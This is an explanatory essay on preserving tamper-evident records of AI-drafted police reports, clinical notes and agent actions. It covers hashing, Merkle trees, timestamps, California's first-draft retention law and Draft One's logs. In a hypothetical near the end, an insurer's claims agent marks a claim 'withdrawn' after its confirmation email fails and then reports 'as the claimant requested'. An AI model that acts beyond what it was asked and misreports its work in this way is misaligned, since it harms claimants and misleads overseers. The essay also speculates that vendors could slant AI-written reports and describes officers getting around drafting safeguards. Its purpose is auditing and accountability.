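A chain of custody is the record, in order, of who held an item of evidence and what they did to it. When an officer seizes a bag of powder, she seals, labels and signs for it, and every later holder signs too. According to the review *The Chain of Custody in the Era of Modern Forensics*, the label needs a unique number, the place, date and time of collection, and the signatures of the collector and any witnesses. The review also recommends tamper-evident bags or tape. If the seal is intact and the signatures leave no gap, the laboratory probably tested the powder that the officer seized. But the paperwork can't show that she found it where she said she did. If the signatures have a small gap, US courts usually admit the item and let the jury weigh the gap.

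Files need a different kind of seal because anyone with access can change them without leaving a visible mark. The main international standard is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). It defines a digital evidence copy as the data together with some means of verifying it. The standard covers what investigators do after an incident, but not "forensic readiness", the preparation an organisation makes in advance. It can guide someone who has to copy the street-stop log and hand it over, but it doesn't cover how a department should build the log.

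Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) give more specific advice in *Digital Evidence Preservation*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tell evidence handlers to document where a file came from, hash it as close to the time of collection as possible, and store the hash where people with access to the evidence can't alter it.

SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any size to a fingerprint of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If two hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes, which is why a technician can certify a copy by its hash under Rule 902(14). A match doesn't show who made the file, when, or whether its contents are true. If the department hashed the machine draft and then deleted it, the lawyer couldn't recover the text from the hash.

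Guttman and colleagues list four weaknesses of hashing evidence. Someone can change the evidence before hashing it, or change it later and overwrite the stored hash. Someone can exploit an old hash function to make two versions with the same hash. The evidence or the hash can also change by accident, so they recommend keeping more than one copy. Separate hashes for parts of a large file also help locate the damage.

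AI-drafted reports are most exposed before they are hashed. A draft that exists only in a browser tab has no protection, so the software should hash and save it as soon as the model finishes writing.

### A chain of four entries

A log keeps growing, so one hash made at the start can't cover later entries. A hash chain solves this by computing each entry's hash from the entry's own text and the previous entry's hash.

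Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the table uses a toy version, which counts the letters in the entry, adds three times the previous hash, and keeps the last two digits. In the last column, someone has changed "phone" in entry 2 to "dispatch", so that the officer seems to have deleted only the harmless sentence about a loud party.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
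| 1. Officer opened draft | 18 + 3 × 0 = 18 | 18 |
| 2. Officer deleted phone sentence | 27 + 3 × 18 = 81 | 30 + 3 × 18 = 84 |
| 3. Officer signed report | 19 + 3 × 81 = 262, so 62 | 19 + 3 × 84 = 271, so 71 |
| 4. Officer exported report | 21 + 3 × 62 = 207, so 07 | 21 + 3 × 71 = 234, so 34 |

Anyone checking the log recomputes entry 2, gets 84, and sees that the log has 81. If the forger replaces 81 with 84, entry 3 no longer fits, and repairing entry 3 breaks entry 4. But if he repairs all of them, the chain ends in 34 and passes every check.

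The forger fails only if someone he can't influence already has the original final hash, 07. That one hash is enough because it depends on every entry before it. The outside copy also makes it possible to detect deletions at the end of the log. If someone deletes entry 4, the last one, the first three still form a valid chain, and only a person who knows the final hash or the number of entries will notice.

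The toy function has a flaw that real ones are designed to avoid. If the forger had changed "phone" to "party", which also has five letters, every hash would have stayed the same. Two texts with the same hash are called a collision, and researchers can produce collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. In those attacks the forger prepares both versions before anyone hashes the first one, so an old MD5 hash of an honestly made file still offers some protection against a later swap. Guttman and colleagues accept the older functions where necessary but prefer newer ones. But a department controls the text of its own log before hashing, which is a good reason to require SHA-256 or something equally strong.

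### AuditWeave

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a free software library that keeps a hash-chained log of AI-assisted work. It sorts events into six types: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. Each event lists its actor and links to the events it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence.

In the street stop, the recording would be a source, the transcription a transformation, the model's draft an inference, and the officer's approval an attestation. The library has no type for a person editing a model's text, so a developer would probably log those edits as transformations, with the officer as the actor. For confidential material, an event can hold a document's SHA-256 hash instead of its contents.

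Nakrani tested the library for speed and for detecting changes. Over 10,000 events, recording each one took about 22 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add an unprotected entry to a list. The difference hardly matters when the language model takes far longer to write a draft. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited a field, swapped two events, deleted one or inserted a forged one, and the check detected the change every time. The trials confirm that the code follows the design, and Nakrani claims no more than that.

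Someone who controls the storage can recompute the whole chain after changing it, and Nakrani says AuditWeave cannot detect this attack on its own. Rebuilding a chain of 100,000 events would take about four seconds, because recording took about 39 microseconds per event in the largest test. Nakrani proposes storing the latest hash with an independent service, but that feature is still only planned, as are signed approvals by individual reviewers.

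### One entry among a million

Checking a hash chain from an early entry to the latest hash requires everything in between. That is awkward if the man's lawyer wants to verify one entry and the other million are about other people's cases.

A Merkle tree avoids this problem. Suppose a log has four entries with hashes A, B, C and D. The software hashes A and B together to get AB, hashes C and D together to get CD, and hashes AB and CD together to get a single root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the department gives the lawyer that entry plus D and AB. He hashes the entry to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, hashes AB with CD, and compares the result with the root, all without seeing the other three entries.

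Each extra level doubles the number of entries, so a tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The proof for one entry among a million is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof can show that this month's log contains all of last month's entries.

A Merkle proof depends on everyone having the same root. A department could keep two trees, one with the deletion and one without, and give each side a different root. Publishing the root prevents this. The proof shows only that an entry is in the tree, not that the department logged everything.

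### Signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

To make a digital signature, the signer's software hashes the file and uses a secret private key to produce a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show that the right person used the key or that the file's contents are true. The typed name that Draft One requires is not a digital signature in this sense. If the vendor's server held the officer's key and signed for her when she clicked a button, the signature would show that the server used the key, and the login record would have to show that she was the one who clicked.

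Signing a log protects it from an intruder who has access to the storage but not the key, but not from an administrator who has both and can rebuild the chain and sign it again.

Trusted timestamps help with that, because someone outside the department holds the signing key. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the department sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs both together and returns the result. The authority never sees the report. If the hash of the machine draft has a timestamp of 22:42, the draft existed by then, and nobody in the department can produce a different draft next year with the same time on it. The draft could be older than its timestamp, though, and the timestamp doesn't show who or what wrote it.

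Write-once storage prevents data from being overwritten or deleted, either permanently, as on a recordable CD, or until a set date. It can therefore preserve the original words, whereas hashes and signatures only reveal that something changed. It is weaker proof than they are, because a file copied from it looks like any other file, so somebody has to testify about how the system worked. Some products also let a senior administrator lift the lock early, so a lawyer should ask whether the product in question allowed this.

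### False entries and missing ones

All of these methods protect an entry only once it is written, so they will preserve a false entry too. If the officer copies a sentence from a chatbot on her phone, the log will list it as typed, with a valid signature and timestamp. If the computer's clock was an hour slow, every entry will have the wrong time, although an outside timestamp would expose that. AuditWeave assumes that events are recorded honestly, as any system of this kind must.

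Missing entries are harder to detect. If the officer generates a first draft with logging switched off, discards it and generates a second with logging on, the chain of entries is still unbroken because the first draft was never logged.

A missing log entry can be detected only if something outside the log shows that the entry should exist. A dispatch record of a stop should have a matching report, and a drafting request should have a matching saved draft. The company that runs the language model has its own count of requests. If it processed 412 requests from the department in a month and the department logged 409, someone should look for the other three. Requests to a chatbot on a private phone wouldn't appear in either count.

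### Who should hold the trail?

The department is the obvious candidate to keep the editing log, because it already has an evidence room, a duty to disclose, and staff who are used to signing for things. But it also has an interest in the outcome of its cases, and many American departments are too small to have IT staff. Guttman and colleagues warn that criminals often target government systems, including with ransomware, and recommend keeping evidence files off the internet or behind strong protection. An editing log is hard to keep offline while officers are working, but a daily copy can be stored offline.

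The vendor is better placed to capture the trail, since its software processes each edit and its staff write the model's instructions. But leaving the trail with the vendor is risky because the contract can end, or the company fail, before the retention period is over. Guttman and colleagues advise having a plan to move the data. ACLU (2026), announcing a report on companies that hold police data, warns that a vendor's employees could "even alter evidence", though it gives no example of anyone doing so. It recommends contractual limits on vendors' access and local storage instead of the cloud. EFF complains more specifically that Draft One "seems deliberately designed to avoid audits". Axon may have had other reasons for its design, but a court would hesitate to rely on a trail held only by a company that chose to keep so little of it.

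A third party, such as a court clerk or a state archive, has less reason to tamper. Giving it all the records would be expensive and would put recordings of victims and witnesses in one more place.

The department could keep the full trail and send only the latest hash each night to the court and the public defender. Guttman and colleagues mention email as a way to do this. They also consider a blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain together, but conclude that running one would be too much work for most evidence units. A nightly email seems sufficient, since a single recipient outside the department's control is enough to expose a rebuilt chain. The department's copy should include the vendor's instructions and the model version in use when the text was drafted.

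### Does the vendor care what the report says?

In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (August 2026), the ACLU's Jay Stanley gives a further reason not to leave everything to the vendor. Companies that sell report-writing software also sell equipment that appears in the reports. Axon makes Tasers, drones and licence-plate readers. Motorola Solutions, which also sells an AI report product, bought the licence-plate reader maker Vigilant Solutions in 2019. A Vigilant training slideshow had advised police to leave the readers out of their reports where they could, saying that mentioning them might teach offenders how to avoid them. Stanley argues that a vendor could now have its AI make such omissions or describe its products flatteringly, and that outsiders know too little about the models and instructions to notice.

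Nobody has shown this happening, and Stanley himself doubts that any vendor is doing it yet. If a draft left out that an officer had used her Taser, she would probably notice, and so would the man she used it on. A vendor caught slanting police reports would lose customers, and prosecutors might have to reopen cases.

Those deterrents aren't fully reassuring. Stanley draws a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests despite the enormous penalties it risked. Licence-plate readers are also much easier to leave out of a report than Tasers. The alert may come before the camera starts recording, the driver never sees it, and an officer with a finished draft in front of her might not think to add the alert.

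A saved trail would help settle the question. If the model's instructions told it to omit plate readers, the trail would show that instruction. Bias that came from training wouldn't appear in the instructions, but a tester could look for it by giving the software pairs of transcripts that differ only in whose product they mention, and comparing the drafts. Neither check is much use if only the vendor holds the instructions and can revise them. Stanley concludes that this much company control is inappropriate in criminal justice. His argument supports taking custody away from the vendor at least as strongly as it supports giving up the software.

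### Keeping the trail checkable for decades

Where no law sets a retention period, Guttman and colleagues suggest keeping digital evidence for a fixed time, such as five years, after the case and any appeals end. In a serious case, this could mean keeping it for decades after the arrest.

Storage wears out first. By conservative estimates, a solid-state drive left without power may become unreadable within a year and a hard disk within two, while tape should last 20 years. Staff therefore have to keep copying the data, and they can use hashes to check that each copy matches the original. Files in a vendor's own format may need the vendor's software to open them, and encrypted files need their keys. The editing log is mostly text, so it can easily be saved in an open format.

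Digital signatures can also become insecure over time. RSA, a widely used signature system, is secure only because nobody can find the two large prime numbers whose product is in the public key. A forger who found them in 2045 could work out the private key, write a new log for the street stop, date it 2026, and add a signature that would pass verification.

Attacks on short RSA keys improved during 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had used the company's AI model and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number. Schneier (2026) described a way to forge 1024-bit signatures without finding the private key. It took 1,380 core-years over five months and worked only on signatures without the usual padding. In November, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper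 to Attack*, reported that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to forge 1024-bit signatures and factor the keys with less computing. Kovacs describes keys of 2048 bits and longer as still secure. US federal guidance ruled out new 1024-bit signatures after 2013, so the records most at risk are old ones and those from systems that nobody updated.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public, and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods based on different mathematics. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They are withholding their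 methods and name no algorithm, so a records manager can't tell whether the signatures on her department's files are affected. But the announcement is a reason to find out which algorithms those signatures use and how she would replace them.

RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, describes how to keep old evidence valid through such a change. Suppose the street-stop trail gets a timestamp in 2026 that relies on a 2048-bit RSA key. In 2034, while that key is still safe, the archive gets a new timestamp from a stronger system, covering both the trail and the old timestamp. If someone breaks the old key in 2045, a judge can still rely on the second timestamp, which shows that the first one existed in 2034, when nobody could have forged it. One new timestamp can cover a whole archive if the archive arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. If the hash function weakens, the archive has to hash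 all the documents again with a better one, so it must have kept them.

Signatures have to be renewed before they are broken, and the break may come without warning. A printed hash avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rely on a signature. In the 1990s the company Surety began publishing a weekly hash of its customers' records in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, so a forger would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

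Archives will still need to renew their timestamps after moving to post-quantum signatures. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers, using Claude Mythos Preview, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was only a candidate, and no production system depended on it. An archive that expects to keep records for 40 years could reasonably obtain two timestamps at each renewal, based on different mathematics, so that it still has a reliable one if either scheme is broken.

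## What do current laws and products keep?

Hashes and timestamps can protect only what somebody has saved. Since 1 January 2026, California has required police to save some of the records showing how an AI-drafted report was produced. Summaries of the law differ on whether police must keep every draft and whether they must identify everyone who edited the report, so both points need checking against the enacted text.

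### California's Penal Code section 13663

California law requires each police department to have a policy that AI-assisted reports identify "every specific artificial intelligence program used". The report must also carry the standard label on each page or in the body of the text. The officer must sign the report to verify that she reviewed it and "that the facts contained in the official report are true and correct".

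That is a stronger promise than Draft One's default statement, in which the officer says she believes the report matches her recollection. Departments can reword Axon's statement, and those in California probably should. The section defines the official report as the final signed version, so typing a name in Axon's window before pasting the text elsewhere may not be enough.

The section also requires the agency to keep "the first draft created" until it disposes of the official report. For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies at least "the person who used artificial intelligence to create a report" and any video and audio footage used. It doesn't have to keep later drafts or identify editors.

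Vendors may not "share, sell, or otherwise use" data a police agency sends them, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. A fairly wide exception also lets them access the data for troubleshooting, bias mitigation, accuracy improvement or "system refinement".

The confusion about drafts appears even in official documents. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's staff newsletter *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) refers to "early drafts" in its background paragraph but to the first draft in its list of duties. The machine-generated summary in *California SB 524*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, first states that agencies must "retain drafts", then gives the correct rule a few lines later.

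The definitions also limit the law's reach. A first draft means a draft that AI alone produced, and the section applies to systems that draft narratives from camera footage or turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. An officer who typed her notes into a chatbot and asked for a report might fall outside the section, as might the English officer in *R v Gibson*, who gave Copilot an interview transcript. The writing assistant that reworded sentence 8 of the street-stop report probably falls outside too. A police association had warned legislators that the bill could cover spell-checkers, and the narrower definition addresses most of that concern.

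Section 13663 sets no penalty and doesn't require courts to exclude a report whose draft is missing. If a department had lost the draft of the street-stop report, the man's lawyer would have to rely on general rules about missing evidence.

### From "all drafts" to "first draft"

The bill, SB 524, originally required much more. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB524 Compare Versions* (2025) shows the text Senator Jesse Arreguín introduced in February 2025 alongside an amended version from March. Both versions required police to keep "all drafts created before the final report". The drafting program had to retain every change the person preparing the report made, and its audit trail had to identify anyone who changed the report.

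By July, the bill required keeping only the first draft. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that police officers complained about the cost of keeping everything, but it doesn't explain why legislators narrowed the duty. The analysis is also a likely source of the confusion about editors. Its summary lists two things the audit trail must identify, as does the enacted law, but the bill text printed a few pages later lists three, including the person who made any changes.

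The table compares both versions with the nine items that would let someone reconstruct a report. The last column shows what Draft One keeps if the department has turned on the setting that saves drafts.

| Item | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted | Draft One with saving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source recording | Identify the video | Identify the video and audio, if any | Recording's ID in the log |
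| Transcript | Not required | Not required | Shown beside the recording |
| Model, version and settings | Program name | Program name | Version not in the log |
| Instructions and officer's notes | Not required | Not required | Log shows only whether she added notes |
| Machine draft | All drafts | First draft | Original draft |
| Edits | All changes, and who made them | Not required | Not saved |
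| Warnings on screen | Not required | Not required | Log shows the incident type she entered |
| Approval | Not required | Signed verification | Typed name and the statement's wording |
| Export | Not required | Not required | No entry beyond the signature |

If a department kept only what the law requires for the street stop, the man's lawyer could still compare the first draft with the signed report. He would see that the model had written "into", that the officer had changed "refused to", and that she had deleted the sentence about the phone. The first draft is probably the most useful item on the list apart from the recording.

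But he would misread sentence 8, where a writing assistant reworded what the officer had typed about the man's right hand. With only two texts to compare, he would think the assistant's wording was hers. He would make the same mistake with any sentence her sergeant had changed before approving the report.

The law also doesn't require any record of the notes an officer gives the software. If she had typed "he reached into his waistband" in the notes box, those words would be hers, but they would appear in a draft that the law treats as the machine's. Axon's log would at least show whether she added notes. A department using another product might not have even that record.

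A second draft could mislead him more seriously. Draft One has buttons for a shorter or longer version. Suppose the first version left out the waistband, the officer pressed "Longer", and the next version included it. The law requires the department to keep only the first version, so comparing it with the final report would suggest that she had added the accusation herself. Axon's guide describes the saved text both as the initial version and as the one the officer reviewed before inserting it, but here those would be different drafts.

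Commenting on the bill's signing, EFF wrote that the first draft would let judges and defence lawyers readily see who wrote which portions. That is true if the officer generated only one draft and nobody else edited it. The original bill would also have covered cases where the officer generated several drafts or someone else edited the text.

### Utah and other states

Utah legislated first, in 2025. According to EFF's review of that year, Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any police report that generative AI wrote wholly or partly, and the officer must certify that she checked the report for accuracy. The law doesn't require departments to keep the draft, so if Heber City's police had filed the frog report, they would have had to add a disclaimer but not save the text that showed what the software wrote.

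EFF expected many more states to regulate or ban AI-written reports during 2026. In August, Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* still described the rules as lagging behind the technology. In states without such rules, the general laws on public records and disclosure to defendants still apply. EFF is unsure whether products like Draft One comply with record-retention laws, and that may depend on whether a state treats an unsaved draft as a record.

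### What Draft One keeps

In July 2025, an EFF investigation concluded that police could not lawfully use Axon's Draft One if the California bill passed, because Axon had deliberately designed it not to keep drafts. The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, had told legislators that the software already had every feature the bill required and that departments would only need to adjust its settings. EFF was right that the software did not keep drafts. The governor signed the bill on 10 October, and Axon's guide dates the new draft-saving feature to December, just before the law took effect.

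A department that turns the feature on gets a plain-text file of the original draft, marked as AI-generated, with some metadata. The file leaves out the absurd sentences that some departments have the software insert, because the software adds them later. Draft One still doesn't save the officer's edits, and it discards what she dictates while editing in Axon's evidence system. She can also generate a report without a recording by describing the incident aloud. Axon doesn't store that description either, so the saved draft would be the earliest surviving version of her account.

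A California department could break the law by choosing the wrong option for deleting drafts in Axon's evidence system. One option deletes drafts when the recordings behind them reach the end of their retention period, but California law requires a draft to be kept as long as the report, which may be much longer than the recording is kept. Axon's guide tells departments in that position to leave the option off and keep the drafts indefinitely.

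In Axon's records system, a draft disappears when the department expunges the report. It also disappears if someone redacts the narrative while partly sealing a case, although the redacted report remains. Axon advises departments that want to keep the draft to download it first. A California department that forgot to download it might be in breach of state law.

The log now shows when the software finished a draft, when anyone downloaded or deleted one, and any changes to the retention settings. If a department's drafts from one month were missing, a lawyer could find out whether somebody had turned off saving that month. In 2025, EFF found no way for a department to list its Draft One users, although Axon had that information. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-drafted reports for a journalist, an Axon representative said the company tracked them internally and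 exported the data. The current guide describes a usage report that covers every officer.

By default, Draft One won't write reports about felonies or arrests, though a department can lift both restrictions. If the software blocks a request and the officer then changes the incident type or charge level to get a draft, the log shows both attempts. A lawyer might ask why the officer briefly listed a felony as a misdemeanour.

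Other safeguards are less informative. A department can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words before they submit a report. In Warren, Michigan, officers testing the software had to write as little as 10% of a narrative themselves, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). But Axon's software counts moved words as changed, so an officer could meet the requirement by swapping two sentences. Without a log of edits, her supervisor couldn't tell that from careful correction. EFF also reports that Axon told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers get around these safeguards at least three times.

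Axon may know more about officers' edits than the police do, because it runs an optional programme that compares drafts with submitted reports. Axon (2025) tells participating departments that it removes personal information from the summaries, that no Axon employee looks at the department's data, and that it may keep the summaries for up to seven years unless the department asks for earlier deletion. California's exception for system refinement seems to allow this. A summary would probably be hard to match to one street stop, but it could show how often officers correct a particular kind of error.

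Products that compete with Axon's work in similar ways, though less is public about what they keep. According to the Assembly committee, Truleo also drafts from body-camera audio, leaves bracketed gaps for the officer to fill, and adds a disclosure at the end of the narrative. The committee doesn't say whether Truleo keeps the first draft. California's duty to keep the first draft falls on the police department whichever product it buys, so the department needs to find out before it signs the contract.

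### Compliance and prosecutors

The evidence on compliance consists mostly of instructions. On 15 December 2025, 17 days before the new law took effect, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department told its staff about the law and said that a change to its manual or a directive was "expected to follow". San Diego's police asked vendors for information about report-writing programs in July 2026 and were still considering whether to use one in October, according to *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026).

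EFF has promised to monitor compliance, but outsiders will find that difficult. EFF says its guide to requesting these documents covers records that are often impossible to obtain, and California exempts police reports from public disclosure. Defence lawyers are better placed because they can ask for the first draft in a particular case, and if the department can't produce it, they have found a breach.

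Prosecutors can act without new laws because they decide which reports to accept. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, said it was refusing AI-assisted narratives "for now" and hoped they would become reliable in the near future. Before any law required it, the Santa Clara County District Attorney in California suggested that police disclose their use of Axon's Draft One. One police department in the county, Campbell's, started using the software before Axon had finished the disclosure feature, according to EFF.

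The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, has taken the milder position of advising caution. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found in September that a small but growing number of the state's departments were using the software. A prosecutor could also accept AI-assisted reports only when they come with the AI draft. Her office could then check a disputed sentence before filing charges, and she would not first learn of the draft at trial.

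An Australian test shows why a saved draft might be useful. Fradella and White recount an October 2026 ABC News report about a police force that tried Draft One on a past case. In the draft, someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". The testers caught the error because they were looking for errors. If an officer had signed a report containing that sentence, a saved draft would have shown where it came from, but according to Axon's guide, the draft-saving feature is available only to American police.

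In an article published on 1 December 2026, Fradella and White, professors of criminal justice and criminology, judged the early evidence for these products unpromising. The next day, The Independent reported growing concern as more departments adopt them (*AI Police Reports Are a Growing Concern*, shared on Drudge Retort by the user qcp).

### Drug makers and brokers

Other industries have had detailed rules on electronic records since long before language models. Suppose a technician in a drug factory finds that a batch has overheated, asks a chatbot to write the incident report, and pastes the answer into the factory's quality system.

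The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such records under 21 CFR Part 11, a rule from 1997. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails of "operator entries and actions that create, modify, or delete electronic records". Later changes must not hide earlier entries, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The trail would show that the technician's account created the report at 14:10 and preserve every later correction. It wouldn't show that a chatbot wrote the text, because the system would record the text as her entry. Since 2003 the FDA has said that it will use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, although other drug rules may still require similar documentation.

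Part 11 requires an electronic signature to state its meaning, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. If the technician signed as reviewer instead of author, the record would be more accurate about her role, but it still wouldn't identify the author.

Under the FDA's 2013 guidance on clinical trial data, sponsors should identify the originator of each piece of data, which can be a person, a computer system or a device. The agency had laboratory instruments and similar equipment in mind, but a sponsor could list an AI drafting program in the same way. Of the older rules considered here, this is the only one with an obvious place to record that a machine supplied the entry.

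Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep many kinds of business record, including copies of the messages they send to clients. Brokers previously had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite. Since 2023 they have been able to use a system with a complete time-stamped audit trail instead, from which they can recreate the original record if someone changes or deletes it. The trail must include every modification, its time and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible.

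If a broker has a model write an email recommending a bond fund, the record kept under this rule includes the email and shows that it came from his account, but not that a model wrote it. When the SEC adopted the audit-trail alternative, it explained that the audit trail applies to final records, not to drafts that the rules don't otherwise require brokers to keep. A prompt such as "make this sound safer than it is" would not be covered by the audit-trail requirement.

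The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokers, has suggested keeping more records. Its 2026 oversight report mentions storing prompt and output logs, and tracking which version of a model a firm used and when. Those records would cover most of what a lawyer needs to trace the email, but the suggestion is not a rule.

### Hospitals

The security rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on medical privacy, requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" containing patients' data. The rule doesn't list what to record, and its purpose is to catch people looking at files they shouldn't see. Certified health-record software has to meet more specific standards, which require the log to show the user, the patient, the time and the type of action.

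In Dr Sugimoto's case, such a log might show that his account created a note at 15:20 and signed it at 15:24, but it wouldn't show that software had changed a mention of pine needles into a record of intravenous drug use. HIPAA requires hospitals to keep certain documentation for six years, but lawyers disagree about whether the requirement covers raw logs.

Records kept under FDA, SEC and HIPAA rules mostly identify accounts, so a hospital could give its note-taking software its own account. If the software saved its draft under that account before the doctor opened it, the ordinary log would show that the software created the note and the doctor changed it. Together, the log and a saved copy of each version would separate much of the machine's text from the doctor's at little cost. This method fails when the doctor works in the vendor's app and pastes the finished note into the hospital's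 system, because all the text is then recorded under the doctor's name.

Some health-record systems already go further and record whether text was typed, copied or imported. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017), in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, used this feature of their hospital's software to examine 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians in San Francisco. In a typical note, clinicians had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%, for example from lists of medicines. The software was therefore tracking where words came from years before AI note-takers became common. Text from a note-taker would presumably count as imported, like laboratory results, unless the software had a separate category for it.

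### The doctor's recording

The audio is often the first record to be lost. In 2023, the Permanente Medical Group in California gave thousands of clinicians an AI note-taker that transcribed visits without keeping a recording. In 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla, another supplier, erased the original audio, so nobody could compare its transcript with what the patient had said. Both had privacy reasons for limiting what they kept. Abridge, a competitor, lets the doctor select a passage in the draft and see the part of the conversation it came from. This resembles the links to source moments in the street-stop table, but it works only while the source exists.

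Software suppliers may keep drafts longer than hospitals do. In the study at the University of California, Davis, the software company supplied the figures on how much doctors had edited 960 notes, so it must have had access to both the drafts and the final versions. A patient's lawyer who asks only the hospital for drafts might therefore miss some that the supplier still has.

Lawyers in malpractice cases already use the logs. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York trial court ordered a hospital to hand over the audit trail of a patient's record. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court also ordered disclosure, partly so that the patient's lawyers could check whether the records they had received were complete and unaltered. Logs are useful in these cases because they show who opened a file and when, even if the notes don't.

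When AI drafts a note, the time between opening and signing it matters more, because a doctor who signed a two-page note after eight seconds can hardly have read it. But a log entry that he "modified" a note doesn't show which words he changed, so a lawyer also needs the note's earlier versions. Those versions may begin only when the text arrived in the hospital's system, after the doctor had finished editing it in the vendor's app.

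In November 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group that uses Abridge, alleging that it recorded his appointment without permission and that the note said he had been told about the recording and had consented. If he is right, the record contained false evidence of his consent, which the software may have added. According to his complaint, the hospital told him that Abridge would keep the audio for about 30 days.

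A patient usually has at least a year to bring a malpractice claim, and often two or more. If the man with HIV found the entry about drug use six months after his appointment, the hospital's log could show which doctor signed the note. But if recordings were deleted after 30 days, the recording of what he said about pine needles would have been gone for five months.

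## How should the log of an AI agent be designed?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and sometimes other agents. It can add an entry to a company's files before anyone has read it, whereas a doctor or police officer still has to sign what drafting software writes.

In the street stop, the man's lawyer could compare the model's draft with the version the officer signed. An agent writes every word of its log entry, and there is no signed version to compare it with, so asking who wrote the words doesn't help a lawyer. She needs to know what the agent had read, what it was asked to do, what it tried before writing the entry, and who it was acting for.

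An agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it. The model only generates text. When that text contains a request (a "tool call"), such as one to open an email, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model is working from, and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model generates a closing message.

### Ten lines behind one entry

Suppose the insurer in the storm case replaces its call-summary tool with two agents. A claims agent reads incoming emails and updates claim files, and a call agent answers questions about phone calls. On Monday the claimant tells the handler, as before, "If that's holding everything up, leave the water part out for now." On Tuesday she emails, "Please pay for the roof first, as I said on the phone." Half a minute later, her file shows the water-damage claim as withdrawn.

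A good log of that half-minute would have ten lines. The parent column gives the line that set each step going.

| Line | Time | Parent | Who acted | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:15:02 | None | Mail system | Started the claims agent for the home-claims department | Started |
| 2 | 09:15:04 | 1 | Claims agent | Read the claimant's email | Succeeded |
| 3 | 09:15:09 | 1 | Claims agent | Asked the call agent, "Did the claimant withdraw the water-damage claim?" | Accepted |
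| 4 | 09:15:11 | 3 | Call agent | Requested the recording of Monday's call | Refused: no permission |
| 5 | 09:15:12 | 3 | Call agent | Read the transcript of the call | Succeeded |
| 6 | 09:15:19 | 3 | Call agent | Answered, "Claimant agreed to withdraw the water-damage claim." | Delivered |
| 7 | 09:15:24 | 1 | Claims agent | Tried to set the claim's status to "on hold" | Failed: status must be "maintained", "withdrawn" or "escalated" |
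| 8 | 09:15:27 | 1 | Claims agent | Tried to email the claimant to ask for confirmation | Failed: mail server timed out |
| 9 | 09:15:31 | 1 | Claims agent | Set the status to "withdrawn" | Succeeded |
| 10 | 09:15:33 | 1 | Claims agent | Reported, "Status updated as the claimant requested." | Finished |

The word "withdraw" first appears in line 3, in the claims agent's question, before either agent opened the transcript. The claimant didn't use it in her email or on the phone. The call agent could have answered no, but the wording of the question may have made "agreed to withdraw" a likely reply.

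Line 7 would probably help her lawyer most. It records that the claims agent requested a status matching what she had said, and that the database rejected it because the insurer's list had no such value. Line 8 shows that nobody asked her to confirm. Line 4 shows that the call agent never had the recording, so a transcription error could have misled it too. The same log would protect the insurer if the transcript in line 5 had read "I'm withdrawing the water claim", because she would find the entry hard to dispute.

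Without a log designed for agents, the insurer would probably have little besides line 9. A database's audit trail usually records changes to data, and the other nine lines changed nothing in the claim file. The mail server might show that some program opened the email, and the phone system might show a refused request and an opened transcript, with each system using its own account name and clock. More generally, according to a draft on audit architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, existing audit systems often capture isolated events and don't consistently represent who delegated what, what the user wanted, or how permissions changed.

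The question and answer in lines 3 and 6 are the easiest to lose because they pass directly from one agent to the other, so no outside system would normally record them.

### Rules for the log

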